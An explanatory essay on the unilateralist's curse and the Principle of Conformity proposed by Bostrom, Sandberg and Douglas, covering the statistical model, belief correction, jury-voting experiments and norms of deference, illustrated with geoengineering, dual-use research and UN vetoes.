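# The Principle of Conformity: Thomas Douglas and colleagues on how to prevent harmful unilateral action

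## What the Principle of Conformity asks, and when it applies

The Principle of Conformity is a proposed rule that people, institutions or states should become less ready to act on their own judgment when each of them can take some far-reaching step without the others' agreement. It is meant to counter a statistical problem called the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning agents can each launch a project, the one who overrates it most decides for everyone, so harmful projects go ahead too often.

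Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Thomas Douglas developed the idea together while at Oxford. Bostrom, a philosopher with a background in physics and artificial intelligence, directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Sandberg, a computer scientist by training, was a senior research fellow there. Douglas qualified as a medical doctor in New Zealand before turning to philosophy, and is now Professor of Applied Philosophy at the Oxford Uehiro Institute. They first presented their argument in a 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, and published a revised version in *Social Epistemology* in 2016 as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

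One of their opening cases concerns the climate. Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates a net benefit and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost a degree. This can happen even if no nation is selfish or reckless, because declining to release aerosols does not stop anyone else from releasing them. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that the technique is cheap. If most cities could afford it too, someone would almost certainly start, even with most of the world opposed.

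There are also historical cases. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have brought in wild rabbits, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin did, importing a dozen or two for hunting and "a touch of home". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues are less sure what to make of the case of *The Progressive*, an American magazine. In the late 1970s its staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, although the four governments thought to know it had each kept it secret.

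### The winner's curse

The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, an idea Thaler (1988) traces to a 1971 paper by three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. The company kept finding less oil than it expected on sites where it had won the drilling rights. An excerpt in Fortune (2025) from a new edition of a book on the subject explains that the company won the auctions where its own geologists were unusually optimistic.

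In Thaler's classroom version, students bid for a jar of coins. Very probably, the average bid will be well below the coins' value and the winning bid will be above it. The winner can overpay even when the bidders as a group are too cautious, because their estimates vary and the highest bid wins.

It also requires a value that is the same for everyone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), contrasts a charity dinner with a celebrity, which is worth whatever each bidder feels it is worth, with a raw diamond that dealers want to cut and resell. The diamond has one resale value, which the dealers estimate differently. A dealer who wins learns that every rival estimated it lower. The winner of the dinner learns nothing comparable, because the bidders were not estimating a shared value.

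The unilateralist's curse has the same structure as the diamond auction, but the people involved have different aims. A bidder wants the diamond if it will profit her, and only she loses if she is wrong. In a unilateralist situation, each member of a group can act regardless of the rest, and each wants the initiative to happen only if it will do good overall. A member who acts on a mistaken judgment harms everyone.

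### The model

Suppose *N* agents can each undertake an initiative whose true value to the common good is *V\**, which is positive if the initiative would do good and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows *V\**. Each agent's estimate equals *V\** plus an error, and the errors are drawn independently from one distribution. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. A naive agent acts whenever their estimate is above zero.

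Take a harmful initiative, so that *V\** is negative. An agent holds back if their error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which has probability *F*(−*V\**). Since the errors are independent, all *N* agents hold back with probability *F*(−*V\**)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is therefore

1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*.

With normally distributed errors of mean zero and standard deviation 1, the formula gives these figures:

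| Agents | Someone acts, *V\** = −1 | Someone acts, *V\** = −2 | Nobody acts, *V\** = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | practically nil |

Bostrom and colleagues write that at *V\** = −1 the risk passes 50% with four agents. It is actually slightly below 50% with four agents and passes 50% with five. This does not affect the argument.

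A harmful initiative goes ahead if even one agent is too optimistic, whereas a good one fails only if every agent is too cautious. As the last column shows, five naive agents therefore gain nearly the full value of an initiative worth +1 but suffer an expected loss of 0.58 on one worth −1, compared with 0.16 for a lone agent. The second column shows that the curse is worst for moderate harms, those about as large as the agents' typical error. Each agent is less likely to undertake a plainly terrible initiative, but the chance that at least one will do so approaches certainty as *N* grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it.

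The problem arises even if no individual is biased. The errors in the model are symmetric around zero, so any one agent is as likely to underrate the initiative as to overrate it. Optimism would worsen the problem, but it would mislead a single decision-maker too. General pessimism would offset some of the effect, but a large enough group would still contain someone whose error in the initiative's favor outweighed it.

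Bostrom and colleagues compare the result with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century argument for the wisdom of groups. The theorem holds that if voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. In a unilateralist situation, however, the highest estimate determines what happens, and it becomes less accurate as the group grows, even as the centre of the group's opinions becomes more accurate. If agents' errors follow a standard normal distribution, the highest estimate overshoots the truth by about 1.16 on average among five agents and by about 1.87 among twenty.

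The most important assumption here is that the agents' errors are independent. Twenty governments that read the same climate models will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the risk at *V\** = −1 would be 15.9%, the same as for one agent, rather than the 96.8% for independent errors. Real groups fall somewhere between those figures, and the model can't be used to determine where. It does show that the curse can arise without bad motives and that it grows with the number of separate judgments.

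### The wording, condition by condition

The principle is that agents who act out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation should reduce their "likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" to the level that one would expect, beforehand, to lift the curse. A policy lifts the curse if one should expect it to remove any excess or shortage of initiatives the curse would otherwise cause, supposing all agents in such situations followed it.

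The first condition is that the agents are motivated by the common good, which Bostrom and colleagues understand broadly. They take it to depend partly on the wellbeing of all persons and other morally significant individuals, but they do not equate it with the sum of that wellbeing. How wellbeing is distributed may also matter, and so may things that are valuable in themselves. The agents need only be trying to promote the same thing and disagree about whether the initiative would promote it.

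They must also be able to act alone, meaning that any one of them can settle the outcome, not just take a step towards it. Armstrong describes a researcher whose software has found a promising anti-malaria molecule but has also flagged possible side effects. He argues that the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, since drug development has many later stages meant to catch such dangers. One optimist cannot put the drug on the market, so the highest estimate of its value does not determine whether it is sold. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such later check exists, and he gives rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies as examples. Most of the remedies work only if agents recognise that they are in a unilateralist situation, though they need not always know who the others are.

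The principle requires agents to reduce their likelihood of acting, but not to rule out acting altogether. Suppose an initiative is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and five agents could launch it. If all five are naive, the expected value of the outcome is about 0.21. If all five resolve never to act, it is zero, which is worse than the result of the curse because the group loses every good initiative along with the bad ones. If each agent acts only on an estimate above 1, the expected value rises to about 0.43. An agent who never acts therefore violates the principle by replacing an excess of initiatives with a shortage. The proper reduction grows with the number of agents who could act, and it is zero for someone who is the only one able to act.

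Agents also set the level in advance, based on what they should expect across the range of values the initiative might have. A nation that holds back under the principle has not misapplied it if the nation later learns that the aerosols would have done good, even though it missed that benefit.

The largest gap is the assumption of universal compliance. Lifting is defined on the assumption that everyone follows the policy, which real agents cannot count on. If one of the five agents facing an initiative worth −1 abstains entirely and the other four stay naive, the risk falls only from 57.8% to 49.9%. Bostrom and colleagues tell each agent what share of restraint would suffice if all took theirs, but they do not work out how much more, or less, an agent should do when the others ignore the rule.

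The principle also leaves open how to comply. The agents might pool their evidence, correct their own estimates, or keep their opinions and leave the decision to a group or an authority.

### Spoiling

Some initiatives need everyone's cooperation, so any one agent can block them. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if all things weep for him, but one giantess refuses, so he stays there. Treaties that every signatory must ratify work the same way.

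The mathematics is the same, with the sign reversed, when any one agent can block an initiative. A good initiative then fails if a single agent underrates it badly enough, so the outcome depends on the lowest estimate. The United Nations Security Council matches the five-agent case, since each of its five permanent members can veto any non-procedural resolution. If a resolution were worth +1 and the five members judged it naively with independent errors, the chance of a veto would be 57.8%.

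The Soviet Union used many vetoes in the Security Council's early years to keep new members out of the United Nations, and national interest surely explains a good share of all vetoes. But governments also defend vetoes by appeal to the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States blocked a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements on the ground that it would impede peace talks. So far as such reasons are sincere, the principle applies, and following it means being slower to veto. This lets more things happen, so the principle is not general advice to be cautious.

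### How strong it is, and what falls outside it

Bostrom and colleagues claim a *prima facie* case for the principle, meaning one that stands unless something outweighs it. A countervailing bias might outweigh it, such as deference to authority or fear of punishment, if it already discourages people from acting alone. They consider the case decisive only where the curse pushes a group towards lone action more strongly than such pressures hold it back.

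Another limit concerns motive. Self-interested agents can also do harm by acting alone, and the 2013 draft by Bostrom and colleagues distinguishes two ways this happens. Their interests may conflict with the common good, or they may overestimate what they stand to gain. Only overestimation resembles the curse. When interests conflict, an agent can do harm even if its estimate is accurate, so correcting for error will not help.

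Later writers have not always kept to this. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) applies the name to a race between two states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. In Tan's model, the first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, but if the system escapes control, both sides suffer the same catastrophic loss, *D*. Waiting offers no protection from a rival's failure, so *D* does not affect the choice between leading and following. Both sides race because they want the prize, even when they agree exactly on the odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise treats the rivalry between the United States and China as a potential security dilemma, in which fear of being overtaken drives the competition.

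Tan uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for a variant in which each side believes its own safety work is better than its rival's. This is closer to the original curse, because overrating one's own safety work can be an honest mistake. But Bostrom and colleagues assume that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, whereas in Tan's variant the value depends on who does, and if one side holds back, its rival goes ahead instead.

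Greater danger has opposite effects in the two models. Among five naive agents, doubling the harm from −1 to −2 cuts the chance that anyone acts from 57.8% to 10.9%. In Tan's variant, a larger catastrophe makes each side readier to deploy. Suppose deployment costs 1 and a state puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%. By Tan's formula, the state will deploy once the prize is worth about 0.83 if the harm from a catastrophe, *D*, is 5, but only about 0.33 if *D* is 8. To follow the Principle of Conformity, a state in that position would have to give up the race to a rival it trusts less, and the principle was not meant to settle whether it should.

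## Correcting beliefs: shared deliberation and adjustment for the selection effect

If the agents had correct beliefs about an initiative, they would not need a rule requiring them to hold back, so Bostrom and colleagues start with two ways to correct beliefs. In the collective deliberation model, the agents share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. In the meta-rationality model, which requires no contact between them, each agent adjusts their own estimate because their estimate will decide the outcome only if everyone else is less optimistic.

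### Pooling what the group knows

When agents deliberate, a joint estimate determines whether they act, rather than the highest estimate in the group. If their errors are independent and equally large, the best joint estimate is the average, which cancels much of the error. If four agents facing an initiative worth −1 average their estimates, the chance that it goes ahead falls from 49.9% to 2.3%. They also have a 2.3% chance of missing an initiative worth +1. In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues describe fully sharing information as ideal when the agents can do it.

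Agents often can't deliberate together, because communication takes time and money and they may not know who the others are. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to trigger the split, so a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments and could reveal the same thing. At first he vowed to tell no one, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project.

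When the disputed action is disclosing information, consulting widely means carrying out part of it. Rotblat could hardly have consulted other physicists beforehand, because asking them would have spread the idea. In a hypothetical case, HIV vaccine researchers have accidentally made an airborne strain and disagree about whether to publish. They can discuss it among themselves, but each outside expert they brief is one more person who knows about the strain.

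Honest deliberation also requires more than good will. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe 2016) notes that voters who mind every kind of mistake equally have no reason to misreport what they know. Once they differ enough in how much they mind each mistake, some may have a reason to mislead the others. Two of the HIV researchers might care only about the common good, yet one might fear a new weapon much more than a delayed defense against it. That researcher would have a reason to play down the encouraging evidence.

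Still, some experimental evidence supports talking before a decision. Bouton and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Goeree and Yariv, who found that the voting rule had much less influence on a group's decision when people could communicate before the vote. Talking first should therefore also reduce the damage done by a rule that lets one person decide for the group.

### Aumann's theorem and its limits

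People often still disagree after sharing all the facts that are easy to pass on. But in 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people cannot disagree about a probability if they meet two conditions. First, they start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before any of them has seen evidence. Second, their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the others' figures, knows that the others know theirs, and so on. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence.

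Suppose one nation puts the chance that aerosols would do good at 70% and another at 30%. Once they exchange figures, the optimistic nation should infer that the other has seen something discouraging, and the pessimistic nation should infer that the other has seen something encouraging. Both revise, announce their new figures and revise again. Any remaining gap is a sign of evidence that one of them has not fully taken into account. They don't need to exchange the evidence itself, which makes the theorem attractive when evidence is bulky or hard to explain. If the theorem applied to all agents in a unilateralist situation, they would share one estimate and the curse would disappear.

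Bostrom and colleagues doubt that sharing probabilities helps much in practice. Their main worry is that it assumes the agents have the same prior. Two governments may start with different views of how often large interventions in nature backfire, and if that difference didn't come from evidence, learning each other's figures may not remove it. The economist Robin Hanson and others have tried to weaken the assumption of a shared prior, but it remains contentious. The agents would also have to make their honest probabilities common knowledge, and the obstacles to deliberation apply here too, as when Rotblat was unable to consult other physicists.

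### Asking what one's own decision would change

Bidders in an auction can protect themselves from the winner's curse without talking to one another. A dealer bidding for a raw diamond should offer no more than she would expect it to be worth if she learned that every rival had valued it less. Economists call lowering a bid in this way "bid shading", and Bostrom and colleagues apply the idea to unilateralist situations.

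An agent's choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts. If some other nation is going to release the aerosols anyway, a government's own decision changes nothing, so it can ignore that case. It should suppose that every other nation has looked at its own evidence and declined, and ask what the release would be worth given those refusals, which are evidence against it.

In one example, four agents expect initiatives to vary in value around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their estimates have the same standard deviation. One agent estimates an initiative's value at +1. Because true values and errors vary equally, the agent should expect about half of that estimate to be error, which leaves an expected value of 0.5. If the agent then supposes that the other three estimates are all below 1, the expected value falls to almost exactly zero. Only an estimate above 1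 therefore justifies acting.

In general, the best threshold for *N* agents is the value of *T* that maximizes the group's expected result. The 2013 draft gives it as

*T*opt(*N*) = argmax over *T* of ∫ *V* · *P*(*V*) · [1 − (1 − *F*(*V* − *T*))^*N*] d*V*.

Here *P*(*V*) is the prior probability density of an initiative worth *V*. If errors are symmetric, *F*(*V* − *T*) is the chance that one agent's estimate of *V* exceeds *T*, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one of the *N* agents acts. The formula multiplies each possible value by its prior probability and by the chance that the initiative goes ahead, then adds up the results. Under the example's assumptions, the best threshold is 0 for a lone agent, 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

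The table compares this adjustment with the alternatives.

| Who decides | Wrongly acts, *V\** = −1 | Fails to act, *V\** = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Four naive agents | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| Four agents with a threshold of 1 | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Four agents who average their estimates | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The threshold makes the group miss some good initiatives. But four agents who use it still undertake more good initiatives and fewer bad ones than a lone agent would, even without communicating, because any of the four might form a strong estimate and a weak one is no longer enough to act on.

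The draft's other formula, for what an agent should believe given that they are the most optimistic, averages over every estimate the agent might have had. Read literally, it produces no correction, because agents who are alike each have a one-in-*N* chance of being the most optimistic whatever the initiative is worth. The correction appears when we hold the agent's own estimate fixed, as in the example. This problem doesn't affect the threshold.

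The reasoning is reversed for spoiling. A permanent member of the Security Council considering a veto should suppose that the other four are willing to let the resolution pass, and ask whether it still looks harmful enough to block.

To adjust for the selection effect, an agent must have some idea of how many others could act, how reliable everyone's judgment is and how far their errors are independent. The agent must also know how the others are deciding. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real agents will have different priors and overlapping information, and that allowing for this makes the model far more complex.

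### Why the right adjustment depends on the others

The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows how much depends on this. It borrows its mathematics from *Convicting the Innocent*, a 1998 paper by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer about juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. One vote to acquit blocks a conviction, so a juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. A juror with doubts may infer from this that the others have seen stronger evidence, and vote guilty too. If enough jurors reason this way, they can convict an innocent person whom few of them privately thought guilty. According to Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says that the unanimity rule creates "perverse incentives" and that a larger jury could be more likely to convict the innocent.

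The essay applies this to the HIV researchers. In its example, any of fifteen researchers can publish, and publication is as likely to do good as harm. Each researcher's private impression is right 75% of the time. If each publishes whenever their impression is favorable, a paper that would do harm comes out 98.7% of the time.

Yet a researcher who expected the others to publish whenever their impressions were favorable would not publish. Her decision matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, which would mean that all fourteen have unfavorable impressions. Given those and her one favorable impression, the chance that the paper would do good is about one in 1.6 million.

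Now suppose all fifteen follow this argument and resolve to say nothing, whatever they think. The others' silence is then no evidence, since they would have been silent in any case. She has only her own impression to go on, and it is right 75% of the time, so she should publish. Neither rule is stable, because if everyone follows it, each person has a reason to break it.

Under the stable rule, researchers with an unfavorable impression never publish, and those with a favorable one publish with a probability of about 15%. Each colleague's silence is slight evidence of harm, and the silence of all fourteen has exactly the weight of one unfavorable impression. This cancels the researcher's own favorable impression, so she thinks harm is 50% likely and is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example in a note, with a green light that is correct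 75% of the time. They add that the probability of acting on it should fall as the number of agents rises.

Fifteen researchers who follow this rule still publish a harmful paper about 43% of the time and suppress a beneficial one about 18% of the time. These figures approach about 42% and 19% as the group grows without limit. When both kinds of paper are equally common, the fifteen err about 30% of the time, which is worse than a single researcher acting on her own impression, who would err 25% of the time, and much worse than a majority vote of the fifteen, which would err less than 2% of the time. The fifteen also publish in 62% of cases although only half the papers deserve it, so even the best adjustment they can share leaves them publishing too often.

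The four agents in the table did better than a lone agent because their estimates varied in strength, and each could hold back unless its estimate was strong. The researchers have only a favorable or an unfavorable impression. Since no favorable impression is stronger than another, they can show restraint only by leaving some of the decision to chance.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that the best strategy identical agents can share is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single agent can improve the expected result by departing from it. His agents have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate, so they all adopt the same strategy. Because they are interchangeable, a change of strategy by one agent has the same effect on the expected result, to a first approximation,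 as all *n* agents making 1/*n* of that change. So if one agent's departure improved the expected result, a small step in the same direction by all of them would too, and the original strategy would not have been the best.

When the strategy involves chance, the equilibrium is weak. One researcher could publish on every favorable impression without worsening the expected result, provided that the other fourteen kept to 15%. If all fifteen did the same, they would be back at 98.7%. Armstrong also notes that agents might do even better if someone could assign them different roles, and the 25% error rate of a single designated researcher supports this.

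His theorem doesn't cover how to respond to people who haven't adjusted. In the four-agent example, a threshold of 1 is right only if the other three use it too. If they are naive, their inaction means all three have estimates below zero, and the fourth agent's best threshold rises to about 2.5. If the three would never act, it falls to zero. So an agent should be more cautious than the shared rule requires when colleagues are reckless, and bolder when they are timid.

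### Whether people reason this way

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that adjusting for the selection effect may typically be infeasible, because people only approximate ideal reasoners and the value of a real initiative rarely comes as a single number they can adjust. Experiments on the same kind of reasoning, some of them older than the paper, are slightly more encouraging.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put people in juries of three or six, with majority or unanimity rules and with or without deliberation. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even when their private information pointed towards innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

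The experiment by Bouton and colleagues is closer to a unilateralist situation and measures how far people fall short. A computer chose between a jar with 70% blue balls and one with 70% red balls. Nine students each saw one ball from the chosen jar and then voted on which jar it was. The group's answer was blue only if all nine voted blue, so a single red vote made the answer red. The students played fifty rounds, learning the result after each, and the researchers analyzed the last twenty-five.

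A naive student would force the answer red on every red ball. In equilibrium, students would do so 23% of the time, but they actually did so 47% of the time. The groups were wrong in 38% of rounds, compared with 34% in equilibrium and 48% if everyone had simply followed their own ball. Groups that voted by majority were wrong in 12%. Students differed in how they voted, however, with 31% always forcing the answer on a red ball and 41% always voting blue. Many evidently took the others' votes into account, but too many did not, and the rest could not fully make up for them.

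Other jury experiments are consistent with this. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries than earlier work, again found that jurors adjust, but generally less than the theory predicts. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, did not tell voters how reliable their information was, as is usual outside a laboratory, and found that they could still vote strategically.

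Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, designed a voting experiment to separate the ability to imagine being decisive from the ability to draw the right conclusion from it. Depending on how much feedback they received, between 50% and 80% of the participants behaved non-optimally, mainly because they had trouble extracting information from hypothetical events. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, study how people revise their beliefs in response to evidence they have only imagined receiving. A later version of their paper suggests that people treat hypothetical signals as less informative than they are. This is a serious weakness in a unilateralist situation, where an agent usually has to imagine the others' refusal.

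Experienced firms seem to handle the winner's curse better. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, who looked for the curse in US federal auctions and found the firms' bidding impressively rational. But firms that bid repeatedly can learn from their mistakes, because they find out what they have bought and lose money when they overpay. A government deciding whether to cool the planet, or a laboratory deciding whether to publish a dangerous result, may face the choice only once.

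*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test. In its eight main experiments, 1,518 participants all wanted the same outcome as the others in their group but had different information about how to get it. Some experiments gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, while others had laypeople play games for money. Participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They usually acted too often, as the curse predicts.

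One of the games had two boxes, only one of which held a prize. The group opened the first box unless a member chose to open the second, based on a private clue. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a 2025 computer simulation of this game, fits simple formulas to the results. According to these formulas, with three players and a small prize, people act once they are about 76% confident, close to the ideal of 75%. With forty players, the ideal rises to about 96%, but people's threshold only reaches 77%. These are one programmer's approximations, but they suggest that people are cautious enough for a small group and hardly adjust as the group grows.

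Lewis and colleagues also found that people sometimes decline to act even when acting looks desirable, because they dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome. This reluctance reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. But it comes from a wish to avoid blame, which people can feel without inferring anything from the others' silence.

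## Deferring in action: institutions, votes and designated authorities

An agent can also follow the Principle of Conformity without changing their mind. In the moral deference model, agents keep their own opinion of an initiative but leave the decision to a group, a rule or an authority. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". A government might remain convinced that releasing aerosols would do good, and argue for it in public, but refuse to release them on its own. The model applies when agents can't lift the curse by talking or by correcting their beliefs. It is less demanding than the threshold calculation because people can follow a rule without estimating anyone's errors.

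### Letting the tallest decide

Under the paper's simplest rule, which is deliberately arbitrary, the tallest person able to undertake the initiative does so if and only if they believe its value is above zero. Everyone else does nothing, regardless of what they believe.

Letting the tallest of the five decide removes the group's bias because height has nothing to do with optimism. Unlike the most optimistic member, the tallest is as likely to underrate the initiative as to overrate it.

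But the group now makes mistakes as often as one person would. Nobody checks the tallest person's judgment, and the decision doesn't use what the other four know. If the tallest person is biased toward the initiative, the group's decision is too. Bostrom and colleagues also think it very unlikely that such a norm would gain wide acceptance. As worded, the norm covers only undertaking an initiative, though they note in the 2013 draft that a similar rule could govern spoiling. In the Security Council, for instance, that rule would let only one permanent member use its veto.

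The table compares the rule with other ways in which five agents might decide.

| How five agents decide | Goes ahead, *V\** = −1 | Goes ahead, *V\** = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| The tallest decides alone | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| They pool their estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |

These figures are calculated from the paper's assumptions, not measured in real groups. The assumptions are that everyone complies and that errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. If initiatives worth +1 and −1 are equally common, the average result is 0.21 for naive agents, 0.34 when the tallest member decides, 0.47 with a vote and 0.49 with pooled estimates, compared with 0.5 under perfect knowledge.

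A vote does well because a harmful initiative passes only if at least three of the five agents badly overrate it. Pooling does slightly better because it takes account of how strongly each agent is for or against the initiative, while a ballot records only which side the agent takes. Both advantages depend on the agents' errors being independent. If all five made the same error, every row of the table would show 15.9% and 84.1%.

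### Deferring to existing institutions

Bostrom and colleagues take three other norms more seriously. Under one of them, agents should defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if universal deference to them would lift the curse. Laws often do this by requiring a democratic decision or by giving one body authority over a field. The agents don't need to consult one another each time, but the institution must already exist and its rules must be known. The norm is attractive mainly because many people already accept the institutions it relies on.

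Deferring to an institution fails where no institution covers everyone who could act. Suppose that every laboratory and company in twenty countries obeys its national law on releasing aerosols, and that no international law exists. The most optimistic government will allow a release, so the unilateralist's curse recurs among governments. The norm of deferring can also require people to obey a biased procedure.

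In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) considers when scientists doing dual-use research, whose results people could use for good or harm, may leave judgments about misuse to regulators. Some scientists have claimed that they need not consider how others will use their results. The best argument Douglas finds for this view appeals to a division of moral labour, in which regulators assess the risk of misuse and scientists get on with science. Lawyers rely on a similar division when they argue only for their own client and trust the court system to produce just verdicts. Regulators can combine scientific, security and ethical expertise, and they can assess a whole kind of research at once so that each laboratory doesn't have to repeat the work.

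Douglas replies that this division of labor works only if both sides do their part. When he wrote, research ethics committees generally looked at how scientists carried out a study, not at what others might do with its results, and most funders ignored misuse too. When a scientist left the question to them, often nobody considered it. He argues that even with good regulators, scientists should at least briefly check for themselves when the danger is clear and severe.

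His argument concerns misuse, but it also helps show when the institutions norm applies. If a regulator never examines a kind of research, each laboratory is left to decide for itself, so deferring to the regulator does nothing to lift the unilateralist's curse.

### Voting, and guessing how a vote would go

Where no suitable institution exists, agents can create a procedure. Under the voting norm, each agent should promote a majority vote among those who could undertake the initiative, obey the result and encourage others to obey it. A majority vote in effect follows the group's middle estimate, so one very optimistic member can't decide the outcome alone. It also reduces bias if the members' biases are at least partly independent. In a note to their draft, Bostrom and colleagues add that Condorcet's theorem holds under weaker conditions than its original ones, since voters need only be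 better than chance on average and their votes can be somewhat correlated.

This norm requires a lot of communication, since the agents have to find one another, agree on a question and trust each other to accept the result. It also doesn't specify what an agent should do before the vote, or if the others refuse to hold one. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that another procedure might be better, since majority voting has well-known problems. For example, three members who expect a slight benefit can outvote two who expect a disaster.

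The third norm is for agents who can't communicate. Each should bring about the outcome if and only if they judge that a majority of the agents able to bring it about would vote for it. If everyone predicts correctly, the result is the same as in a real vote. An agent might therefore have to undertake an initiative they privately think is harmful.

To predict what a majority would favor, agents need some independent knowledge of what the others think. Suppose initiatives are as likely to do good as harm, and an agent has only their own estimate of an initiative's value. If that estimate is positive, the initiative is probably good, so the others' estimates are probably positive too. The agent will therefore predict a favorable majority exactly when their own estimate is positive, and will act as a naive agent would. Five agents who reason this way would still undertake an initiative worth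 −1 in 57.8% of cases.

Bostrom and colleagues expect the norm to help somewhat even when people overestimate how far others agree with them, provided that the most optimistic agents realize they are unusually optimistic. Most of the benefit depends on that condition. Since any agent can act alone, one mistaken prediction is enough for an unpopular initiative to go ahead. If most of a group of five opposes an initiative, and each member has an independent 10% chance of wrongly predicting approval, someone will go ahead 41% of the time.

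Because each norm suits different circumstances, Bostrom and colleagues suggest combining them. A group might follow existing law where it is adequate, vote where it can, and fall back on prediction where it can do neither.

### Who should have a vote

Both the voting norm and the prediction norm count only the people able to undertake the initiative. These people are often easy to identify, but Bostrom and colleagues see reasons to include others. Suppose three agents could act and two are in favor, while almost all of the millions of people affected think the initiative would do harm. It may seem wrong for the two to prevail. Another option might be to give a vote to everyone competent to judge the question, whether or not they could act on the answer. Changing who votes can reverse the result, since officials who know a secret may want to keep it when the public would want it released,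 as perhaps with the papers Daniel Ellsberg leaked about the Vietnam War.

Giving a vote only to those able to act can also skew the result. A country that decided long ago that cooling the planet was a bad idea may never have built the aircraft to do it, so it would have no say, while all the countries that liked the idea enough to build them would get a vote.

There is also a case for leaving some agents who could act out of the vote. Suppose that four of five nations agree to obey a vote on a geoengineering project, and the fifth wants to vote but intends to ignore the result if it loses. The fifth nation would influence the others' decisions without giving up any control over its own, which seems unfair. Excluding it might also encourage nations to commit to obeying the result.

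But excluding the fifth nation from the vote would not by itself make the group safer. If that nation acts whenever its own estimate is above zero, a project worth −1 goes ahead about 17% of the time, compared with 3% if all five obey the vote. The figure is 17% whether or not its ballot counts, because it acts anyway when it favors the project, and when it doesn't, three of the other four must still vote yes for the project to go ahead. The argument for excluding it therefore rests on fairness and incentives.

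Outsiders can't judge whether to release secret information they haven't seen, and showing it to them would release it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a way around this when the vote is imagined. The researchers who have accidentally made an airborne strain of HIV could imagine that other people knew what they know, then ask whether a majority of those people would vote to release the information in the actual world, where few people have it. The answer is still a guess, and researchers who favor publication may imagine a public that agrees with them.

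### Why obey a decision that seems wrong

Deferring can mean passing up what looks like an opportunity to do good. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people with quite different moral theories could accept this. On one version of rule consequentialism, a rule is a genuine moral principle if it belongs to a set of rules whose general acceptance would have consequences at least as good as those of any alternative set. Because lone action systematically goes wrong, and few people can work out the ideal adjustment to their beliefs, the best set plausibly includes a norm of deference. Deferring would then be right even when acting alone would have done good.

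Others may think that all that matters is whether an initiative serves the common good. For them, a norm of deference is a practical guide. It does not determine which initiatives are right, but people who follow it will more often undertake good ones and avoid bad ones.

In their draft, Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's argument about the authority of law. Raz held that the normal way to justify one person's authority over another is to show that, by obeying, the other person would act more fully on the reasons that already apply to them than they would by following their own view of those reasons.

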